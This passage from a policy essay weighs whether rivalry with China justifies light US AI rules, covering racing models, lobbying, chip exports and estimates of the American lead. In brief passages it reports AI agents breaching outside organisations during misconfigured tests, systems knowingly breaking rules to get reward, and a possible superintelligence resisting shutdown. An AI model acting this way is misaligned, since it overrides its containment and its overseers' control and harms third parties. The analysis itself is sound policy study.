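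Anthropic had a similar problem. On 30 July it disclosed that three of its models had breached three outside organisations during misconfigured tests going back to April (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026). It disclosed a fourth incident in September (Reuters, *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*, 2026).

These breaches required no action by a foreign enemy. They weaken the assumption that a country becomes safer whenever its own developers go faster. They also show that a company may take days to realise that it is the attacker. If OpenAI's agents had broken into a Chinese bank or ministry during those days, Beijing might reasonably have suspected the US government.

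It's less clear which rules would have helped. The breaches occurred during tests for dangerous capabilities, and many proposed laws would require more such testing. A law that required tests but not containment could lead to more such accidents. Rules requiring companies to contain their agents and report breaches quickly fit the problem better. But OpenAI had already tried to isolate its agents, and a legal duty to do so wouldn't by itself have made the isolation work. The incidents also don't show that competition with China made either company careless.

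### Being overtaken, going to war and losing control

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, by Matthew Rendall, Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Leonard Dung, examines how an all-out race to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, would affect international relations. It describes three dangers: the United States might be overtaken, the race might start a war, and people might lose control of the technology.

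The simplest danger of racing is being overtaken. At most one country can win, and it may not be the one that started the race. This is correct, but it is a limited argument against racing, because a country that stays out can also fall behind. It is a reason not to provoke a race that might not otherwise happen, and Rendall and his co-authors doubt that China is racing to superintelligence yet.

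An AI race could lead to war in several ways. Faster military AI would leave leaders less time to decide in a crisis, and a weaker country might hand some of its nuclear decisions to machines. AI is also harder to count than missiles, so two governments could each think they were stronger. If one seemed close to a decisive advantage, the other might attack to prevent it. Rendall and his co-authors give reasons to doubt that such an attack would happen. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and attacking a nuclear power over its data centres would be extraordinarily risky. They still think a race would add to the danger in a crisis over Taiwan, which produces a large share of the world's advanced chips.

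Rendall and his co-authors consider loss of control the gravest danger. Developers train AI systems by rewarding behaviour they want, but a system can learn to get the reward in unintended ways and may act differently after training. They cite the reports on the Hugging Face attack as evidence that current systems knowingly break rules in pursuit of reward. A superintelligent system with the wrong goals might resist being switched off. In a 2023 survey they cite, 40% of AI researchers saw at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. Racing would leave less time to work on this problem, encourage secrecy and make it harder for the United States and China to cooperate on safety. Officials who think losing to a rival is as bad as annihilation may also accept a very high risk of disaster.

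Of these risks, only loss of control has much to do with domestic AI rules. A duty to test models before release might catch a model that had learned to deceive its developers, but it would do little to reassure Chinese generals who feared an American breakthrough, and it wouldn't determine which country achieved one first. The paper mostly recommends safety research and international cooperation, so it supports domestic rules indirectly, by arguing that going faster carries risks.

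### A model of racing and safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes a mathematical model in which sensible competitors knowingly accept that trade-off.

In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* builds the AI first, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI then works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster, whatever precautions the losers took.

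A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity towards the others. A team with *e* = 0 doesn't care who wins, while one with *e* = 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster, which is roughly how Bessent talks about a Chinese victory. The parameter *μ* determines how much capability counts compared with risk-taking. If *μ* is large, the most capable team usually wins regardless of what anyone does about safety, but if it is small, cutting precautions can decide the race.

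Armstrong and colleagues then look for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices that no team can improve on by changing only its own. In the simplest case, no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. Every team picks the same safety level and wins with probability 1/*n*. Suppose one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount *ε*.

- Its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*. Winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e* to it, because the AI works with probability *s* and its own success is worth *e* more than a rival's. The cut therefore gains it *ε* × *s* × *e*/*μ*.
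- In the 1/*n* of cases where it would have won anyway, a disaster is now more likely by *ε*. This costs it *ε*/*n*.

Teams keep cutting until the gain equals the cost, which happens at

*s* = *μ*/(*e* × *n*),

or at complete safety if this comes to more than 1. More teams and more enmity therefore mean fewer precautions.

Armstrong and colleagues also work out what happens if each team knows its own capability, and if everyone knows everyone's. Putting some numbers into their formulas gives these probabilities of disaster:

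| Setting | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows every team's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 1, *μ* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1, *μ* = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5, *μ* = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Two teams, *e* = 1, *μ* = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

Halving the enmity or doubling the importance of capability makes a large difference to the risk. Adding teams usually increases the risk, except when teams know only their own capability and capability matters a lot. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams.

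Surprisingly, the race is more dangerous when everyone can see who is ahead, because the leader then takes only as many precautions as its lead allows. Let *Δ* be the leader's advantage in capability over the second team, *s* the leader's level of safety, and *e* the enmity between the teams. To overtake, the second team would have to cut its own safety to just below *s* − *Δ*, so winning would be worth about *s* − *Δ* to it. Letting the leader win is worth *s* × (1 − *e*). These are equal when *s* = *Δ*/*e*, and if the leader were any more careful, the second team would try to overtake. The leader is therefore reckless when its lead is narrow, and completely safe only when its lead is at least as large as the enmity.

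The trap is easiest to see with two teams when *e* and *μ* both equal 1 and neither team knows its own or the other's capability. Each team chooses a safety level of 0.5 and can expect a payoff of 0.25. If both chose complete safety, a level of 1, each would still win half the time, but with no risk of disaster, so its expected payoff would double to 0.5. But either team could then raise its expected payoff to about 0.54 by dropping to a safety level of about 0.8 while the other stayed at 1.

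### From developers to governments

The model describes development teams, but it can also apply to governments if their laws determine how careful their developers are. Two governments could then each loosen their rules for reasons that made sense at home and both end up worse off. Reducing hostility between them would help, as would an agreement.

Several things change, though, when the competitors are countries:

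- A government sets a minimum, and its companies decide whether to exceed it. American companies also race one another. A law that bound all of them would stop them from undercutting each other on safety, even if China did nothing. This is a strong reason for domestic rules, and companies can't easily get the same result by making promises.
- The model has one race, one winner and one choice of safety level. Governments can watch each other for years and respond. That makes cooperation easier than in the model, provided that each can tell what the other is doing.
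- A disaster in the model hurts everyone equally, and only the winner can cause one. The Hugging Face attack hit an outside company, and a developer in fifth place could cause the next one. If a country's developers mostly endanger people at home, its government has a reason to regulate them whatever its rival does.
- The information in the model is about capability. Armstrong and colleagues don't consider what would happen if rivals showed each other their precautions, and they note that secrecy can get in the way of trust. Their result is therefore a weak argument against the US and China exchanging testing methods.

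The model also assumes that precautions always slow development, which Abiri disputes. If he were right that well-designed rules don't, there would be no trap, because each country would adopt them out of self-interest. He attributes the weak rules partly to company interests and partly to a human tendency to see contests as zero-sum. Both arguments therefore support stronger rules, but for partly incompatible reasons. Abiri's supports better information and less lobbying, while that of Armstrong and colleagues supports an agreement.

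### Slowing down while holding China back

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026, Amodei argued for slower development. He proposed outside evaluators inside the laboratories, a coordinated pace of progress across the industry, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for anyone else, and Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026).

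Amodei was still concerned about China. In the 2023 testimony that Abiri quotes, he said that pausing American development would only "hand over its power" to adversaries with different values. His call to slow down, combined with Anthropic's support for tighter chip controls, is a hybrid position in which the United States slows its own developers and tries to slow China's too. Slowing AI down would give political institutions more time. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei had compared AI to the hobbits of *The Lord of the Rings* and those institutions to Treebeard, a tree creature who needs a whole day to greet another tree.

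The hybrid position accepts much of the race argument, including the dangers of Chinese leadership, but proposes a different way to stay ahead. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, took the more usual position in August 2026 when he called for actions that "accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals", as Rendall and his co-authors quote him. Rendall and Zuckerberg both want to slow rivals, but they differ on whether American companies should use any of the resulting lead to make AI safer.

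The case for using a lead to improve safety is older than Amodei's essay. In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued that a healthy lead would let the United States "cash in" part of it to get safety right. The model by Armstrong and colleagues gives this some support, since the leader's safety level rises with its lead when all competitors know each other's positions. But the lead has to come from capability, because a country that gets ahead by dropping precautions has already given up the safety that the lead was meant to provide.

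Rendall and his co-authors reply that Aschenbrenner assumes too much. China would have to tolerate the American lead without attacking, and then either accept American terms or be defeated with acceptable losses. Washington would also have to care enough about safety to use its lead for that purpose, and they see little sign of this in the Trump administration.

Amodei's version has a further difficulty, because chip controls might increase enmity as well as widen the lead, and he also wants China's cooperation. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the lead is 0.3 and enmity is 0.5, and that the leader then chooses a safety level of 0.6. If controls raise the lead to 0.4 but enmity to 0.8, the safety level falls to 0.5. Nobody can measure these quantities for the United States and China, so the example shows only that a longer lead doesn't necessarily make the leader choose more safety. The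 hybrid also depends on a government that will enforce the controls, and the Trump administration has been approving chip sales to Chinese buyers.

### If China does not reciprocate

Supporters of the race argument reply that an agreement might be best for everyone, but American law binds only people within reach of American courts. If the United States restricts its developers and China doesn't, they argue, the United States will lose the race and the world will get an unsafe AI anyway.

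The model shows when they are right. In the earlier example of two teams with a safety level of 0.5 each, if one team moves to complete safety and the other doesn't change, the safer team's chance of winning falls from 50% to 12.5%. The probability of disaster falls only from 50% to about 44%, because the other team now usually wins. The safer team has halved its expected payoff for a small gain in safety. A country in that position would be foolish to adopt a strict licensing law or a long moratorium alone.

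A smaller step by the careful team, from 0.5 to 0.55, lowers its chance of winning to about 45% and the probability of disaster to just under 48%. Its expected payoff falls by less than 1%, because a win is now more likely to be safe. So even where safety measures slow development and each side regards losing as a catastrophe, the fear that China won't reciprocate is a weak objection to modest rules. People who make the race argument often overlook this. The larger step does look bad for a country acting alone, which supporters of strict rules often overlook.

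Some measures are worth taking whatever China does. Better security against theft protects the American lead, so a law requiring it could appeal to people who care only about winning. Requiring companies to report escaped agents quickly would protect American companies from one another. Rendall and his co-authors add safety research to the list, because no country benefits if its rival loses control of a superintelligent system. During the Cold War, the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about devices that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. A method for keeping AI under control could be worth sharing for the same reason, although a method that also made AI more useful would help a rival compete.

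More burdensome measures, such as a moratorium, do need reciprocity, and each government needs a way to check that the other is complying. This is a serious obstacle because developers train AI inside ordinary commercial data centres, which are harder to monitor than missile silos, and better algorithms may eventually let people build dangerous systems on widely available hardware. Domestic rules could help a little, since a government can't credibly promise that its laboratories have stopped training a system if it has no right to know what they are training. Registers of large training runs and duties to report incidents would give Washington something to offer in a negotiation and would be much less burdensome than a moratorium, but they wouldn't let it check whether Beijing was complying.

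## The case that rivalry is an excuse for what firms and officials already want

Some critics think that the people who cite rivalry with China as a reason for light AI rules would have wanted light rules anyway. They therefore think that supporters and opponents miss the point when they argue, as they mostly have, about whether the rivalry is a good reason. AI companies want to release products quickly and avoid lawsuits, and many Republicans distrusted regulation long before there was an AI industry. On this view, commercial interest and ideology produce the light rules, and rivalry with China is just the stated justification. According to the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, people with industry motives have been the main users of the arms-race idea since the mid-2010s, and they have used it to resist regulation.

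Showing that the speakers benefit doesn't prove that China is a pretext, since most people who argue for a policy benefit from it in some way.

### Who promotes the idea of a race

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, the Cambridge researcher who co-wrote *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, has made the case in most detail. *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, which he circulated in 2025, compares American talk of a race with how China describes and develops AI. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) quotes his conclusion that the story of a US-China race for global dominance began as a fiction and largely remains one. A race needs at least two competitors who are trying to win, and he finds that almost nobody outside the West promotes the stronger versions of the story. He says the race to artificial general intelligence that does exist is mostly between American companies.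 Many of the people who talk about a race with China stand to gain investment, looser rules or influence from it.

Ó hÉigeartaigh considers it plausible that AI will at some point let the leading country hold its advantage indefinitely, which is the fear behind the rivalry. He also points out that people who regard superintelligence as a fantasy may support some of the same policies, because they think it is important enough to stay ahead in an ordinary strategic technology. Officials who dismiss superintelligence are therefore not necessarily lying when they cite China. For example, Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, has called the idea of imminent general intelligence "a distraction", but he could still be sincerely worried about Chinese competition.

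*When the Chips Are Down*, an April 2026 paper by Ó hÉigeartaigh, Yi-Ling Lu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim, examines how technology companies and investors have used the race story to win policies they want. Lu's article for Transformer, which draws on the paper, describes two groups with different aims. The first, which had the most influence under President Biden, included the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, research centres such as RAND, and Anthropic. It wanted to keep advanced chips from China, partly because its members thought artificial general intelligence might arrive soon. The second, which has the most influence under President Trump, includes the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and a circle of investors around Peter Thiel. It wants fewer rules at home, and some of its members want to sell more American technology abroad.

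Both groups talked about beating China, and policy changed depending on which one the president listened to, roughly as the pretext thesis predicts. But the Biden-era group used the race to argue for restrictions, including on sales that American companies wanted to make, so interested parties don't always push for lighter regulation.

Companies can also profit from talk of a race with China when nobody is proposing rules. Palantir and Scale AI, which sell AI to the military, cited China when they urged the Pentagon to spend more on AI. Palantir won contracts worth up to $10 billion, and Scale AI received a $249 million deal in 2022. Their warnings are poor evidence of a campaign against regulation, because the companies had a commercial reason to make them.

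The critics also have connections. Lu's article discloses that Transformer's main funder, the foundation Coefficient Giving, also funded some of the research centres behind Biden's chip controls and has close links with Anthropic. Readers who discount Andreessen Horowitz's views because of its investments should discount the critics' views somewhat too.

### From Facebook's break-up to AI safety bills

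Mark Zuckerberg used the argument about competition with China against other policies in 2018. That April he testified to the Senate after the Cambridge Analytica scandal over the misuse of Facebook users' data, and a press photographer photographed his notes. His planned answer to any senator who suggested breaking up Facebook was that American technology companies were a key asset for the country and that a break-up "strengthens Chinese companies". In his testimony, he warned that restricting American innovation in areas such as facial recognition would mean falling behind Chinese competitors. Two years earlier he had been courting the Chinese government, and had gone for a well-publicised jog around Tiananmen Square.

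Companies have since used the argument against very different proposals. In 2024 Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website saying that SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety testing of powerful models, would "let China take the lead on AI". OpenAI cited China in its request for looser copyright rules. Arbel and Tokson report that the leader of a technology trade group called the proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI laws "important in the race against China". Antitrust, copyright and safety testing are largely separate issues, but strict rules on any of them would cost large technology companies money.

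This suggests that the companies settled on their conclusion before they looked for the argument. But the evidence isn't decisive, because an executive who sincerely thought America needed its biggest technology companies at full strength would also oppose all of these measures.

Executives have other arguments for the same conclusion. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), a study of Senate hearings in 2023 and 2024, describes how Sam Altman used a story about small businesses to tie unfettered AI development to American values. The study calls this contradictory, since the most powerful technology companies buy AI start-ups, or hire away their founders and staff when they can't. At the same hearings, one speaker warned senators against "adopting regulations that China has put in place". The speaker was using China as an example of excessive regulation, although the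 race argument usually presents it as a competitor that won't hold back.

### Money and appointments

The largest published sum is for elections. In August 2025 OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Andreessen Horowitz launched Leading the Future, a super PAC (a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited amounts). It raised more than $100 million to support candidates who favour the "pro-AI agenda" and to oppose policies that "enable China to gain global AI superiority". Meta launched two super PACs, one to influence AI policy in California and another to support state candidates who agree with the company. It also funds the American Edge Project, an advocacy group that ran advertisements in 2025 about the AI race with China. Lobbying spending is harder to measure because federal disclosure forms don't separate AI from a company's other concerns.

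Donations to Trump's 2025 inauguration attracted a lot of attention but were small by comparison. Nvidia, Microsoft, Qualcomm, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta gave $1 million each, together about 2.5% of the record $239 million the inaugural fund raised. Altman and several other technology executives and investors personally gave $1 million each.

This spending shows that the companies want something from government, but not that they disbelieve what they say about China or that the money got them what they wanted. Despite Leading the Future's budget, Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, and in an NBC exit poll more than half of voters said that AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice. Many of the winners had promised closer oversight.

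Appointments may matter more than donations. David Sacks, Trump's former AI czar, has invested in Meta, Amazon and xAI. Krishnan was a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, and Michael Kratsios, another senior Trump appointee on AI, was a managing director at Scale AI. Vice President Vance worked for one of Thiel's investment firms and received $15 million from Thiel for his 2022 Senate campaign. People with these careers probably share investors' dislike of regulation without anyone paying them to. This makes commercial interest very hard to separate from ideology, and either would produce light rules even without rivalry with China.

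### Chip sales as a test of motive

We can check whether officials mean what they say about China by looking at their positions on chip exports. An official who opposes safety rules because they might erase the United States' lead should also oppose selling advanced chips to Chinese companies, since those chips are among the most important things China needs to catch up. An official who opposes the rules for that reason but approves the sales seems more interested in American companies' profits than in staying ahead of China.

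The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, describes export controls as the only American tool that can slow China's AI development, and credits them with helping American firms gain a seven-month lead. It estimated that the administration's decision to loosen them could advance China's domestic AI computing power by two to three years in 2026 alone. More computing power doesn't translate directly into better models, but it's hard to see how an American law on incident reporting could help China nearly as much.

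By September 2025 the administration had advanced plans to let Nvidia and AMD sell chips to China in return for giving the government 15% of the revenue, according to Axios' *Race with China divides AI leaders, policymakers* (2025). In December 2025, after months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, the administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its powerful H200 chips to approved Chinese customers.

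The public learned the scale of the approvals only in November 2026, when Brian Mast, the Republican chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, released licensing records up to 11 May. They showed that the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips, including 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, as Lau and colleagues report. Both companies are now on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies. The New York Times found that some other approved firms had ties to blacklisted companies or to suppliers of China's military.

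None of the approved chips had shipped by May, and Nvidia said in November that it had since halted H200 shipments to China. The approvals may therefore have done little for Chinese AI so far. But the test of officials' motives is what they were willing to allow, which was a great deal. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* treats the H200 decision as a sign that the US government hasn't consistently been racing.

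In Congress, by contrast, members of both parties tried late in 2026 to add chip restrictions to the annual defence bill. The revised AI OVERWATCH Act, one of the measures they considered, would permanently ban sales of the most advanced chips to China and stop Chinese users from renting them remotely. Mike Johnson, who had said that a moratorium on AI development would make America lose its edge, supported adding chip restrictions, as did the Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries.

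Johnson therefore passes the test, but it was easier than usual to pass that month because the press had reported that a foreign intelligence agency had targeted Huang, and Trump had pressed Nvidia's board to reinstate him after he resigned. The administration also tightened its own policy a little on 16 November, when the Commerce Department issued an interim rule on a loophole that had let Chinese developers rent restricted chips through data centres in other countries.

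The test works less well on companies, because their views on chips tend to follow what they sell. At an Axios event in September 2025, Dario Amodei said that selling these chips to China was "mortgaging our future as a country". Lisa Su, AMD's chief executive, agreed that the most advanced chips should stay under export controls but saw an opportunity to spread American technology around the world. AMD sells chips, while Anthropic buys computing power and competes with Chinese developers who want more of it, so export controls do Anthropic little harm and may help it. Nvidia called the controls "misguided", and a trade group that represents Amazon, Meta and Microsoft has resisted stronger ones. Consistency is better evidence of a sincere motive when the speaker has to give something up. Anthropic's support for government testing of its own models is therefore better evidence of its motives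 than its opposition to chip sales.

### Could a sincere rival of China sell it chips?

David Sacks has argued that the United States is better off if Chinese AI systems run on American chips than if China has a strong incentive to build its own. On this theory, selling chips to China is a way of competing with it, because American suppliers keep the revenue, Chinese chip makers lose customers, and China remains dependent on a supplier that Washington can cut off. Sacks says winning the race means that "the world runs on the American technology stack", by which he means American chips, software and models.

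Experts disagree enough about the controls that someone could honestly hold this view. Phenomenal World (2025) judges that Biden's restrictions were at least as likely to have encouraged Chinese innovation as to have contained it, which is close to Sacks' argument. The same article attributes the change of policy partly to American technology executives seeking profits abroad, so Sacks' argument and the executives' commercial interests both favored the change.

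The licences give mixed support to the theory that chip sales are meant to make China's big commercial developers dependent on American chips. Tencent and Alibaba are obvious customers under that theory, but licences for firms tied to military suppliers are much harder to explain. If China kept developing its own chips at full speed while buying American ones, the policy would be failing to create that dependence, and its sincere supporters should want to reconsider the sales.

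The theory also weakens the race argument against domestic rules. An official who thinks the United States can sell China hundreds of thousands of powerful chips and keep its lead can't easily claim that a few weeks of safety testing would end that lead. He could still oppose testing because it would make American products more expensive or slower to reach foreign customers, but that is a commercial argument with little connection to Scott Bessent's warning that nothing else would matter if China pulled ahead.

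Another reply is that different officials are responsible for the speeches and the approvals. Bessent runs the Treasury, but the Commerce Department issues the licences, so its approvals don't show whether he was sincere when he told a House committee that keeping advanced chips from other countries was very important. This reply is weaker for Trump, whose administration agreed to the H200 sales in the same month that he signed the order against state AI laws. Trump could still have had a reason that nobody has made public, such as wanting something else from Beijing.

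The test becomes weaker as more of the officials who really worry about China accept Sacks' dependence theory. Suppose, using invented numbers, that half of the officials who cite China against AI rules sincerely fear a Chinese lead. Suppose also that 20% of the sincere officials support chip sales, because they accept the theory, compared with 60% of the insincere ones. Of every 100 officials, 10 sincere and 30 insincere ones support sales, so an official who supports sales has a 25% chance of being sincere, down from 50%. If half of the sincere officials accepted the theory, that chance would be about 45%, and we would learn almost nothing about an official's sincerity from their view on chips.

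### Sincere belief and its effect on the rules

Even a perfect test of officials' sincerity about China wouldn't show whether rivalry changed their decisions. Johnson may be sincere about China and also have opposed strict AI rules all his life. If so, he would vote the same way without a Chinese AI industry, which makes China a pretext in the sense used here, even though he isn't lying. An official who fails the sincerity test might still oppose a testing law mainly because of China, but give in to Nvidia on chips. In that case, rivalry affected the AI rules even though lobbying prevailed on chips.

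The pretext thesis can hold even if the fear of falling behind China is real, because a widespread fear may still make no difference to particular decisions. Even critics of the race concede that the fear is real. Alvin Graylin of the Asia Society says that Washington's strategy reflects "genuine strategic concerns" (Graylin, in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*), and Abiri puts national security concerns at the heart of the race framing alongside commercial interests. Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader, has warned that falling behind China on AI would mean falling behind "everywhere".

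Fear of China doesn't produce light AI rules by itself. According to a January 2025 Axios report that Transformer cites, Biden's senior officials were privately preoccupied with preventing China from winning in AI, yet they required developers to report on safety. Trump's officials also cited China but removed the requirement. The difference between the two administrations probably owes more to ideology and to who had access to the president.

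The timing of the repeal also supports this view. The Republican platform promised in July 2024 to repeal Biden's AI order, on the grounds that it held back innovation and imposed left-wing ideas. Trump revoked the order on his first day in office, 20 January 2025, the same day that the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that alarmed Washington. Sacks later said that R1 showed Trump had been right. R1 may have made the repeal easier to defend, but it can't have caused it. Two administrations are a very small sample, though, and American concern about China in 2024 could have influenced the platform without appearing in it.

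The race argument could also be sound even if everyone who makes it is self-interested. A reader can assess an argument about compliance costs without knowing who wrote it, but motives matter much more when the audience has to take the speaker's word for something. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* compares the technology industry's lobbying to past cases in which groups with privileged information and a narrow interest in competitive policies exaggerated foreign threats. Transformer recounts a New Yorker report that in 2017 Altman warned American intelligence officials about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said OpenAI would need billions of dollars in public funding to compete with it. One of the officials later concluded that "it was just being used as a sales pitch".

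## Would domestic rules cost the United States its lead?

Strict rules might make the United States lose its lead over China, even if everyone who says so has a commercial interest in saying it. Whether they would depends on how long the lead is, how much the rules would delay American developers, and how much of that delay would carry over to Chinese developers.

### How long the lead is

"We are leading China by a lot," Trump says in a clip that opens a podcast by the American think tank Brookings. In *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, Qi (2026) wrote in the Chinese newspaper Global Times that the gap had narrowed to 2.7%. Both statements could be true, since a small difference in score can take months to close.

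The 2.7% gap comes from Stanford HAI's annual *AI Index Report 2026*. It uses scores from Arena, a website where people compare models' answers and vote for the better one. In March 2026 the best American model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 1,503, and the best Chinese model, Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview, scored 1,464. If Arena's scores work like the chess ratings that inspired them, voters would prefer the American model about 56% of the time. The percentage gap means very little because the scale has no natural zero. Adding 1,000 points to every score would leave the predicted votes unchanged but cut the gap to 1.6%. Stanford HAI also cites research suggesting that high scores partly reflect models being adapted to the website.

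Abiri relies on older figures of the same kind. The American lead on Arena fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025, and during 2024 the gap on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3. Chinese developers made real progress, but the 0.3-point gap on MMLU is poor evidence that the countries had drawn level, because scores on a test no longer show which models are better once the best models from both countries get close to full marks.

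Estimates of the lead in months are more useful here, because they can be compared with the delay a rule would cause. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many tests into a single index. On that index, every frontier model since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. CAISI, the US government's testing body, evaluated one Chinese model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, in April 2026 and estimated that it was about eight months behind.

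People also often cite the gap between open models, whose weights anyone can download, and closed ones. This is different from the gap between China and the United States, although Chinese companies make many of the best open models. In March 2026, for example, Dola-Seed-2.0, a closed Chinese model, scored higher on Arena than any open model, so the open-closed gap was larger than the Chinese-American one.

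For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch AI took the best open model available and found the most recent date when the leading closed model wasn't clearly better. The average gap was four months. This test favors open models because they only have to come out ahead in 5% of simulated reruns of the scores. The gap grows to six months if the open model must have the higher score outright. Over the same period, the best closed model led by an average of 8 index points. Epoch AI estimates that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so 8 points is about seven months of progress.

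Estimates of how far Chinese models trail American ones depend heavily on the method. Kimi K2.6, an open Chinese model released in April 2026, scored 151.6, between OpenAI's GPT-5 from August 2025 (150.0) and Google's Gemini 3 Pro from November 2025 (153.5). It was about eight months behind counting from GPT-5, which it had overtaken, but only five counting from Gemini 3 Pro, which it hadn't yet reached. The blogger scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, recommends fitting a smooth line through each country's models and comparing the lines, which avoids having to choose which model to count from.

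The gap also varies by skill. Open models trailed by about seven months on a visual reasoning test that uses photographs of furniture assembly, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026 by the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), compared the hacking ability of two Chinese open models with that of closed American ones. One of them, GLM-5.2 from June 2026, did about as well on 70 short tasks as the best closed models of four months earlier. On a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, it got as far as a model released nearly seven months earlier. AISI had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025.

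AISI warned that these results couldn't predict whether open models would match the large jump in hacking ability that two closed American models had made in April 2026. So far they don't seem to have matched it. AISI and CAISI later tested Kimi K3, the successor to K2.6, on 41 Chrome vulnerabilities, and The Decoder reports that K3 beat GLM-5.2 but trailed the leading American models by a wide margin. K3 looks much closer to the American models in ordinary commercial work. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) judges K3 and GLM-5.3 capable of many of the coding and agent tasks that made Anthropic's revenue grow so fast.

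Six months is a reasonable estimate of the lead in released models, though four or eight months would also be easy to defend. The lead in unreleased models may be longer. Epoch AI notes that the leading closed laboratories don't always release their best systems, and that open models tend to do worse on private tests, which their developers can't prepare for.

### How much delay different rules cause

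Over several years, rules that slow research can reduce the United States' lead much more than rules that only delay the release of finished models. Suppose the lead is six months and every American model has to wait two months for approval, but its developer keeps working on the next model in the meantime. The lead falls to four months and stays there. If the rules instead slow research itself by 10%, the lead shrinks by 1.2 months every year and is gone after five years.

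Disclosure duties, such as those in Utah's HB 286, slow AI laboratories very little, because they mostly take staff time and don't make anyone wait to release a model. If a laboratory assigned 20 of its 2,000 technical employees to this work, and its progress depended only on staff numbers, it would lose about four days of progress a year. The loss would probably be smaller, because progress also depends on computing power. Disclosure may even save some time. IBM reports that clearing outside data for use took 58% less time because it had adopted shared standards for recording where data came from. But IBM was describing its own programme, and companies tend to adopt the standards that suit them.

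The delay from an audit depends on when it happens. An annual review of a company's safety procedures can run alongside other work, but an audit of each model before release can delay a launch, especially if few people are qualified to do it. The computing can be cheap. AISI ran its 32-step attack ten times per model, and the ten runs for Claude Opus 4.6 cost about $850 in total. Expert time and waiting for an available auditor are likely to be the larger burdens.

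Licensing, where a developer can't release a model until an official approves it, can cause much longer delays. The most direct evidence comes from China, where Abiri reports that regulators held back ERNIE Bot, a chatbot from the search company Baidu, for about six months for a mandatory security assessment. A delay of that length in the United States would equal the whole American lead. But the process got faster. Eleven companies had approval less than a month after China's rules on generative AI took effect in August 2023, and Abiri says most leading Chinese language models cleared the process within weeks once the paperwork was standardised. The first developer to go through a new licensing system may therefore face a much longer delay than later ones.

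Drug reviews have also become faster, though they started out much slower. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) took a median of 26.6 months to review a new drug before a 1992 law let it charge companies for reviews, and about 9.9 months between 2012 and 2022. Abiri rightly argues from this that clear procedures and enough staff can make regulation faster. But 9.9 months is still longer than the American lead in AI, and that figure excludes the years of clinical trials before a company applies.

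His other licensing example has a similar problem. Britain's financial regulator lets new firms try out products under supervision in a "sandbox", which cut the average time to authorisation by 40%. That figure compares the sandbox with the regulator's usual process, so it shows that a well-run licensing system is faster than a slow one. A country deciding whether to require a licence needs to know how the sandbox compares with no licence. Firms that completed the sandbox also attracted 6.6 times as much investment as their peers, but they may have been better firms to begin with.

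Liability rules let victims sue for harm but don't require developers to wait before releasing a model. Each developer decides how long to test, so a company that fears ruinous damages might delay a model by months while a less worried one releases immediately. Abiri argues that unpredictable enforcement can slow companies down more than fixed steps agreed in advance. That seems plausible, but it's hard to estimate the delay from liability before courts have decided some cases.

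Some of Abiri's remaining evidence is about other questions. He presents a survey of institutional investors as early data on AI regulation, but the investors were talking about digital assets. He also cites a review of 58 studies in which environmental rules led to innovation, and credits California's electric car mandate with helping to produce Tesla. Those benefits took many years, and a six-month lead could disappear long before similar benefits reached AI.

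Abiri also cites the Dodd-Frank Act, the American banking law passed after the 2008 financial crisis, as an example of costly regulation. It raised the industry's costs by more than $50 billion a year, and 90% of small banks reported higher compliance costs. AI bills usually try to avoid such costs by exempting small companies. The FRONTIER Act, for example, would cover only developers who train models with more than 10^26 operations. That exemption protects start-ups but not the national lead, which depends on the large developers the bill covers.

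### The $600 billion estimate

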